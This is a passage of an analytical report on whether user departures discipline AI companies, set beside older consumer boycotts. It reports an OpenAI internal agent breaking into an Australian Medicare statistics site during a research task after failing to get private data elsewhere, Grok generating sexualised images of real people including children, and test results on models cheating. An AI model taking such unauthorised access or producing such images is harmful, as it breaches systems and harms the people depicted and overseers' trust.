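Churn, the share of users who stop using a product in a given period, is more informative because it measures departures directly. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* reports that Grok's US churn fell steadily from 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 36 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, a period that includes both of Grok's scandals. A small group could still have left over the antisemitism while better features kept others from leaving, but a mass departure of American users would probably have interrupted the decline.

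The people most offended by Grok may never have been its customers. In Awan and colleagues' survey, Grok's users chose it above all for its policy on what it will and won't discuss. As with Hirschman's railway, the people who would have pressed hardest for improvement were already using something else. They could still complain about Grok, but they couldn't put pressure on it by cancelling a subscription.

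### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. At least 23,000 images were of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The people in the photographs had usually not chosen Grok, so they could not put pressure on its provider by leaving, and the customers who asked for the images were getting what they wanted.

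X first acted on 9 January 2026, when it limited image generation to paying subscribers. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics found the limit insulting and ineffective. The limit was also partly a sales pitch. Michigan Public found that people without a subscription could still make a few such images before X invited them to pay $8 a month.

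Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. The British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California announced another on 14 January. X announced stricter limits later that day, according to the German broadcaster DW. The limits stopped Grok's account on X from making the images, but in early February Reuters found that the separate Grok chatbot still made them.

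Grok was gaining American market share when X imposed these limits. Its share rose from 14 per cent in December to 17.8 per cent in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, gives a smaller rise, from 12 to 15.2 per cent, although both sets of figures come from Apptopia. Reuters' January figures for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok total 100 per cent, so they apparently exclude all other assistants.

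It is less clear that the images attracted these users. Kantrowitz (2026) notes that downloads surged just as the story broke, but an analyst quoted by Reuters thought the main cause was promotion on X, which puts Grok in its menus and includes it in some subscriptions. Apptopia's data give this explanation limited support, because fewer than 1 per cent of visits to X led straight to the Grok app, and the share of Grok's users who also used X had fallen from 63 to 46 per cent. xAI treated the demand for images as a success. In February an executive told staff that Grok had made six billion images in 30 days, six times as many as a Google tool.

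Grok's popularity declined after the restrictions. Social Media Today, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that monthly downloads of its app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (Aaj TV, 2026) cites Similarweb's estimate that its daily mobile users fell by 12 per cent between March and April. The restrictions may have driven away people who came for the images. But Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek overtook Grok in the same months, and the publicity in January may have produced a peak that would have faded anyway. The restrictions came while Grok was gaining users, so a loss of users can't have caused them.

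Regulators have had some success with X, but it has been slow. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that X changed its systems to block pornography for users who had not verified their age, after Ofcom found that they could still reach it. In October, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law over illegal content. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle argues that the EU should enforce its existing rules before adding more. The existing rules required X to assess the risks of its services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok.

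### Two changes at Anthropic

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start training its models on consumers' conversations with Claude unless they opted out. It would also keep participants' conversations for five years instead of 30 days. Business customers were exempt. The company moved the deadline for choosing from 28 September to 8 October but kept the policy.

The number of people who left would be a poor measure of how many objected, because anyone who disliked the change could turn off a switch and keep using Claude. The share who turned it off would be more informative, and Anthropic could calculate it, but it would still miss people who never noticed the switch, which was on by default. Zou's survey suggests there were many of them. Leaving would not have helped much, since ChatGPT and Gemini already trained on consumers' conversations by default.

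It is unclear whether many people left because of the policy. Claude's web visits grew more than sixfold in the year to October 2026, so any loss was small compared with later growth. Researchers could get a better answer by using the Fiserv card records, which cover that autumn, to compare cancellations at Anthropic and OpenAI, though new models from either company could distort the comparison.

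The second change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks from its models. In earlier versions, the company committed to stop training more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. In the new version, it no longer promised to do so regardless of what its rivals did. The company argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety.

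Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over the Pentagon contract on the same day that Anthropic changed its safety policy. Claude's downloads surged within a week, so we can't tell from that period's usage figures whether anyone left because of the policy change. Many of the new users presumably admired Anthropic for standing by its principles, even though it had just weakened its best-known safety commitment. Some may have known about both and cared more about surveillance and weapons. But Anthropic's refusal was a simple story and widely reported, while the policy change was a revision to a long technical document. Customers who rely on a company's conduct to judge how carefully it trains its models can respond only to the conduct they hear about.

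### The Medicare breach and the dismissed researchers

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails the government released to parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get private data from another health agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the breach to someone climbing a fence without being asked (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

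Customers could not have found this hidden flaw by using ChatGPT, because the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, and customers could not have reacted to it before then.

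Albanese complained to Altman by phone about the delay, and Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been affected. An inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and the Australian government plans an AI safety law for 2027. OpenAI apologised and promised a task force in Australia to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The company had announced a new system for investigating and disclosing such incidents a week before the public learned of this one, so that system can't have been a response to customers leaving over the breach.

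There is no clear sign that Australians abandoned ChatGPT, but worldwide figures would not show whether they did. If eight million Australians used ChatGPT each week and a tenth of them left, its 1.2 billion weekly users would fall by less than 0.1 per cent. Comparing Australian and New Zealand usage before and after 24 September would reveal much more, because the countries are similar and the breach affected only Australia.

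An Australian who left OpenAI might have ended up with a worse-behaved assistant. In Gray Swan's December tests, OpenAI's latest model cheated less often than models from Anthropic, Google and xAI. The tests don't measure hacking, and the agent in the breach was not a public model. But if customers hear about hidden flaws mainly from the company that discloses them, they may punish that company for disclosing them and reward rivals that look less closely or publish less. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. If it had lost subscribers over each one, it would have had a reason to stop publishing them.

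On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models.

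Whoever is right, the case is relevant to market discipline, which starts with finding hidden flaws. Customers depend on people inside AI companies and on evaluators like METR to find them, and the three researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Any effect on ChatGPT's subscriptions would be hard to separate from the effect of the three new models Anthropic released around the same time.

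### Subscribers who sued over slower progress

Some customers have pressed AI companies to be less cautious. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company formed after SpaceX bought xAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

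To a subscriber, an agreement among AI companies to slow down would resemble an agreement to raise prices, since she would get a less capable assistant for the same $20. Switching providers would not help her if every leading company had joined, so a lawsuit would be a more promising way to object. The public might see the agreement differently, because it could slow the race Askell and colleagues described, in which companies release products with less testing.

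A few plaintiffs can bring a suit like this, and subscribers who would welcome more caution have no reason to join it, so it doesn't show that most subscribers want faster development. But it could discourage companies from cooperating on safety even if very few customers agree with it, because the companies risk paying damages and legal costs.

### The cases side by side

The table includes the dismissals and the lawsuit as separate cases. "Unclear" means that the available figures can't separate a loss from other changes.

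| Case | What people objected to | Loss of users | What the company changed | Who else was pressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Excessive flattery | Too soon to measure; trial users had come back more often | Withdrew the update and added tests for sycophancy | Some of OpenAI's own staff |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | A colder replacement | Some cancellations, number unclear | Restored GPT-4o until February 2026 and planned a warmer GPT-5 | Competitors; psychiatric evidence and lawsuits favoured the safer model |
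| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Hate speech | None visible; revenue rose after a new release | Removed posts and announced a block on hate speech | Members of Congress, after xAI had acted |
| Grok's images, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | None visible before the limits; use fell later | Limited the images, incompletely | Governments and regulators in several countries |
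| Anthropic's data policy, August 2025 | Training on conversations by default | Unclear | Extended the deadline but kept the policy | Unclear |
| Anthropic's safety policy, February 2026 | Loss of the promise to pause | Unclear; Claude grew rapidly for other reasons | Kept the new policy | Competition favoured the change |
| Medicare breach, disclosed September 2026 | Unauthorised access and late disclosure | Unclear | Apologised and promised a task force | The Australian government |
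| OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026 | Treatment of safety researchers | Unclear | No reversal | The researchers themselves |
| Subscribers' lawsuit, September 2026 | Alleged agreement to slow AI development | Not applicable; the plaintiffs were subscribers | No known change | The law firms bringing the case |

In none of these cases did a measured loss of users clearly cause a change. Users' clearest successes came when OpenAI reversed two decisions about GPT-4o within days of loud complaints about problems users could see for themselves. One reversal made ChatGPT less sycophantic, but the other restored a model that experts considered less safe. Governments applied the strongest pressure over Grok's images, and they could block the product whether or not its users were happy.

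These controversies are not a fair sample of how AI companies behave, because each became news. Suppose AI companies' models have 100 faults that users would mind if they knew about them, ten are widely publicised, and the companies fix eight of those ten. Someone who studies only the famous cases will conclude that companies fix 80 per cent of such faults under pressure, when the true figure is 8 per cent. Such a study could miss OpenAI's March version of GPT-4o, which was also sycophantic but attracted far less ridicule than the April update. OpenAI brought the March version back as the remedy for that update.

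The famous cases also leave out some of customers' successes, such as faults that a company quietly fixed after the first few complaints. Companies could help correct for both problems by publishing their reasons for changing a model and how many customers cancelled beforehand. In its account of the April update, OpenAI was unusually frank about its reasons but gave no cancellation figures.

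## How boycotts of other companies turned out

The AI controversies are too recent to show whether customers stay away for years, and frequent releases of new models make the figures harder to interpret. Older boycotts in other industries have longer records and often better data.

### Beans and beer

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, an American maker of Latin food, praised President Trump. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", urging people to buy more Goya products. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu measured the result in *Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2022), using the shopping records of 33,486 households that had bought Goya at least once in 2019 or 2020.

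Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent over the next two weeks, after adjusting for seasons, prices and the pandemic. They rose by 56.4 per cent in heavily Republican counties. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Latino customers did not cut their purchases, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?* describes only a small, temporary drop in heavily Democratic counties.

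The Goya buycott outweighed the boycott, although press coverage suggested the opposite. More than 1,500 news stories had Goya in the headline, and only 18 mentioned the buycott. But only 7 per cent of American households regularly bought Goya and so could stop buying it, while anyone could buy a can of beans in support. *Comment on "Frontiers"* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2023) raises the possibility that the publicity worked as free advertising, in which case some of the new buyers had no political motive.

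In April 2023, Bud Light sent a commemorative can to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and conservatives called for a boycott, which lasted. That month, Liaukonytė told MPR News that earlier boycotts had faded within two or three weeks, but that this one might work better because other light beers are such close substitutes (*Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion*, 2023). Substitutes had also mattered, though less, in the Goya boycott, which hurt the company's beans more than its adobo seasoning.

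The economist Aljoscha Janssen tested this using American households' purchases from 2021 to 2023, in a study summarised in the blog post *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026). He compared 585 households that had regularly bought Bud Light with 5,130 that mostly bought other light beers, and attributed only the difference between the two groups' changes in purchases to the boycott.

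The Bud Light households bought about 160 fewer ounces (13 cans) of Bud Light a month, a drop of 34 to 37 per cent. They replaced roughly half of that with other beer and did not buy significantly more wine or spirits. The method may overstate the drop a little, because households picked for buying a lot of one brand tend to move toward other brands anyway. But shop sales in July were also down 26 per cent from a year earlier, according to Fortune (2023).

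Fortune (2024) reported that Bud Light had 6.5 per cent of US retail beer sales more than a year after the boycott began, down from over 10 per cent before it. Its brewer, Anheuser-Busch, lost less than the brand did. Some of its other beers gained market share in 2023, and Michelob Ultra became America's best-selling beer in 2025 (NewsNation's *America has a new top-selling beer, Anheuser-Busch says*). A drinker who switched from Bud Light to Michelob Ultra was still paying the company he meant to punish. Similarly, someone who leaves ChatGPT for another company's app that runs on OpenAI's models is still giving OpenAI business.

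Unlike Goya, Bud Light got no buycott. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) links this to a statement by the brewer's US chief executive that did not clearly back either side. The company then ran advertisements with traditional American themes. The boycott moved its marketing in the direction the departing customers wanted, although other customers, who had not left, wanted the opposite.

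### Tesla's missing buyers

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and later gave about $300 million to Republican campaigns and worked for the Trump administration. Most of Tesla's American customers lived in places that voted Democratic. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many car sales Tesla lost because of Musk's actions.

Tesla's sales had levelled off, but ageing models or new competitors could also have caused this. The researchers therefore compared counties with different shares of Democratic voters, using every new registration of an electric or hybrid car from March 2020 to April 2025.

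Before the Twitter purchase, Tesla's monthly sales were growing faster in Democratic counties. For every 10,000 vehicles on the road, the gap between an imaginary all-Democratic county and an all-Republican one widened by 0.147 cars each month. Afterwards it narrowed by 0.048 a month. The researchers assumed that without Musk's politics the old trend would have continued, so the monthly change they attribute to him is 0.147 + 0.048 = 0.195. A county's missing sales in any month are then:

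0.195 × Democratic share of the vote × months since October 2022 × (vehicles in the county ÷ 10,000)

By April 2025, 30 months later, a county with a million vehicles that votes 60 per cent Democratic would be buying about 351 fewer Teslas a month (0.195 × 0.6 × 30 × 100). Adding up all counties and months gives 1.02 million lost sales.

Extrapolating a straight line over 30 months is risky, so Gillingham and colleagues also estimated lost sales without one. They tracked the difference between sales of Teslas and sales of other electric and hybrid cars. Before October 2022, this difference moved in much the same way in Democratic and Republican counties, but afterwards the two groups diverged. They halved the change in the difference, because a Democrat who buys an electric Hyundai instead of a Tesla changes it by two cars, although Tesla loses only one sale. This method gives 1.26 million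 lost sales. The straight-line estimate and this one equal 67 and 83 per cent of the Teslas actually sold in the period.

These estimates imply that by early 2025 Tesla would otherwise have been selling two and a half times as many cars as it did. Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reports that industry analysts were sceptical. Tesla sold about 671,000 cars in its best year in the US, and the larger estimate implies more than a million a year. Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for even higher sales and was building the capacity.

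The main weakness is that both methods attribute to Musk anything else that turned Democratic areas away from Tesla after October 2022. For example, rival carmakers were bringing out new electric models, which may have appealed most where many people already wanted an electric car. The researchers also assumed that Musk neither attracted nor repelled Republicans. A poll they used as a check suggests that this assumption changes the estimate by at most about 8 per cent.

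The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Tesla's sales trend in Democratic counties reversed shortly after Musk bought Twitter, and other makers of electric or hybrid cars gained nearly all the sales Tesla lost.

Musk told investors in April 2025 that he would spend much less time on government work, after a quarter in which Tesla's profit fell by 71 per cent. He may have been responding to the market, but his type of government appointment was also limited to 130 days a year and was about to run out.

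### Subscriptions and messaging apps

Spotify subscriptions, like AI subscriptions, renew automatically, unlike purchases of beer or new cars. In January 2022 Neil Young took his music off Spotify because it hosted Joe Rogan, a podcaster he accused of spreading misinformation about COVID-19, and calls to cancel Spotify spread on Twitter. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023), in *Rejoinder*, examined the card payments of 1.56 million Americans. After removing the existing growth trend, they found no drop in subscribers or revenue in any of the next eight weeks.

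The researchers suggest that personalised playlists made Spotify users reluctant to leave. They could not tell from their data whether people on the free plan listened less. Spotify is still a closer precedent for ChatGPT than beer is because, like ChatGPT, it has a monthly fee, a stored history and rivals with nearly the same product.

WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, seems at first to be a counterexample. In January 2021 it told users to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February or lose access. Sensor Tower counted 7.5 million downloads of Signal, a rival run by a non-profit, between 6 and 10 January, 43 times the number in the previous week. Telegram said it had gained 25 million users in 72 hours.

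Many of these people had misunderstood the change, which mainly concerned messages to businesses and left private chats encrypted. They were reacting to a pop-up with a deadline. WhatsApp had made a more important change in 2016, when it began sharing some account data with Facebook, but users mostly missed it and there was no comparable rush.

WhatsApp bought newspaper advertisements in India to explain its new policy, postponed the deadline for accepting it to May, and later dropped its plan to limit the accounts of people who had not accepted, but it kept the policy. The Indian government had also asked WhatsApp to withdraw the change, so the delay can't be attributed to users alone.

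WhatsApp grew from about two billion users in 2020 to more than three billion in 2025. Telegram also grew, to more than one billion, and many people kept both apps. If five of someone's 50 WhatsApp contacts move to Signal, that person needs Signal for those five and WhatsApp for the rest. AI assistants don't depend on contacts in this way, so the translator in Berlin can move to Mistral without persuading her friends to come. The WhatsApp case therefore probably understates how many AI users could leave for good.

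### American cloud companies after Snowden

The closest precedent for choosing an AI provider by jurisdiction began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting foreigners' data from American internet companies. Foreign businesses that stored their files with Amazon, Google or Microsoft had the same complaint about those providers that the translator has about OpenAI.

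Forecasters expected heavy losses. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years, assuming they lost 10 or 20 per cent of the foreign market. He drew on a survey in which 10 per cent of foreign respondents had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56 per cent were less likely to use one. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought losses could reach $180 billion by 2016, partly because American customers would leave too.

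Amazon's cloud revenue instead rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. Growth that fast could hide the loss Castro predicted, but if customers did move to European companies just after 2013, the shift did not last. According to Synergy Research Group, European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022, and then stayed there.

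American providers lost some business. In 2014, for example, the German government announced that it would end a contract with the telecoms company Verizon. But most businesses that told pollsters they were less likely to choose an American provider apparently chose one anyway, because no European company offered as many services at the same scale.

In 2016 Microsoft began selling a German cloud designed to give worried customers what they had asked for. A subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to the data, so Microsoft couldn't hand it over alone. The service cost more than Microsoft's standard cloud and received new features later. Microsoft stopped taking new customers in 2018 and closed it in 2021. OpenAI for Germany, run by an SAP subsidiary, has a similar design. Once it is on sale, its sales will also test whether buyers will pay extra for legal protection.

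Snowden's disclosures changed companies' conduct. Google and Yahoo encrypted the traffic between their data centres, which the NSA had been tapping. The big American technology companies also lobbied together for limits on surveillance, and in 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. But Congress kept the programme that targeted foreigners, and renewed the law behind it in 2018 and 2024. In 2018 it also passed the CLOUD Act, which the leading companies supported and which confirmed that American warrants can reach data those companies store abroad. Foreign customers' fears had given the companies a reason to lobby, but the reform mostly protected Americans, who can vote in US elections.

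This precedent may understate the risk for AI companies, because foreign customers in 2013 had seen nothing like the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

### Why firms give in without losing sales

If most boycotts barely reduce sales, it is odd that companies so often make concessions. The sociologist Brayden King has studied this for years. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," he says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*

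King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, argued that boycotts threaten companies indirectly, through media coverage. Using newspaper reports of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, he found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew a lot of coverage, especially if their reputation and sales had already been falling. In this account, lost sales matter mainly because a decline before the boycott makes managers nervous.

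Kellogg School (2011) reports that, in later work, King found a targeted company's share price dropped nearly 1 per cent for each day of national newspaper coverage. For a company worth $10 billion, five days of coverage would cost shareholders almost $500 million, even if no customer left. The scandal itself may have caused some of that fall, since newspapers cover the worst scandals longest. Because King found his boycotts in newspapers, his results provide little evidence about boycotts that no journalist covered.

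Spotify fits his account well. Its market value fell by more than $2 billion around the time of the boycott, though other technology shares were falling too. Within days, the company promised to add advisory notices to podcasts about COVID-19, but it kept Rogan. It made this modest concession without any measurable loss of subscribers, much as OpenAI later amended its Pentagon contract but kept it.

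Coverage also affects what kind of concession a company makes. In *Keeping Up Appearances*, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King found that boycotted companies did more publicly visible good works to repair their image. An AI company under the same pressure might fund a safety charity without changing its model. Boycotts that depend on news coverage are also poorly suited to hidden model flaws, which are harder to explain than a military contract.

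### What the lasting departures had in common

Liaukonytė and her colleagues suggest that people are more likely to act on their politics when close substitutes are available and when others can see what they buy. "No one knows what brand of beans your family buys," Tuchman told Kellogg Insight. But other people see what car someone drives every day, and often what beer they drink. It also matters whether the company has offended its own customers or only people who never bought from it.

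| Case | Easy to replace? | Visible to others? | Offended its own customers? | Lasting loss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goya | Beans yes, seasoning less so | No | Yes | No |
| Bud Light | Yes | Often | Yes, many of them | Yes |
| Tesla | Yes, by other electric and hybrid cars | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it grew |
| Spotify | Partly; playlists stay behind | No | Some of them | None found among subscribers |
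| WhatsApp | Only if contacts move too | Only to contacts | Yes, but not along party lines | None visible |
| US cloud companies | Few rivals of similar scale | No | Yes, abroad | None visible in market shares |

Six well-known cases can't establish a rule, but the Goya boycott shows that offending loyal customers is not enough to make them leave. Goya's customers stayed even though its customer base was the most Democratic among 300 leading grocery brands.

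The only condition AI assistants clearly meet is the availability of substitutes, since card records show that subscribers treat the leading services as interchangeable. Few people can see which assistant someone uses at home, although colleagues may notice at work and some people announce their cancellations online. ChatGPT's users are too numerous and varied to share a political party, and the people Grok offended may never have used it.

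A boycott by users outside the US might turn out differently. When Goya angered its Democratic customers, Republicans bought its products instead. If the US government used an American AI company against Europeans, few people in Europe would subscribe to support the company. But the cloud companies had no such supporters abroad either, and they kept their customers because the alternatives were worse. The success of a European boycott would therefore depend heavily on how good Mistral's assistant was at the time.

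Gillingham and colleagues counted new cars, so the buyers Tesla lost were mostly people who chose another make when they next needed a car, not owners who gave up a Tesla. AI subscribers stay subscribed unless they cancel, but new customers have to pick a company. A scandal could therefore reduce an AI company's new subscriptions for years, even if cancellations returned to normal within a month.
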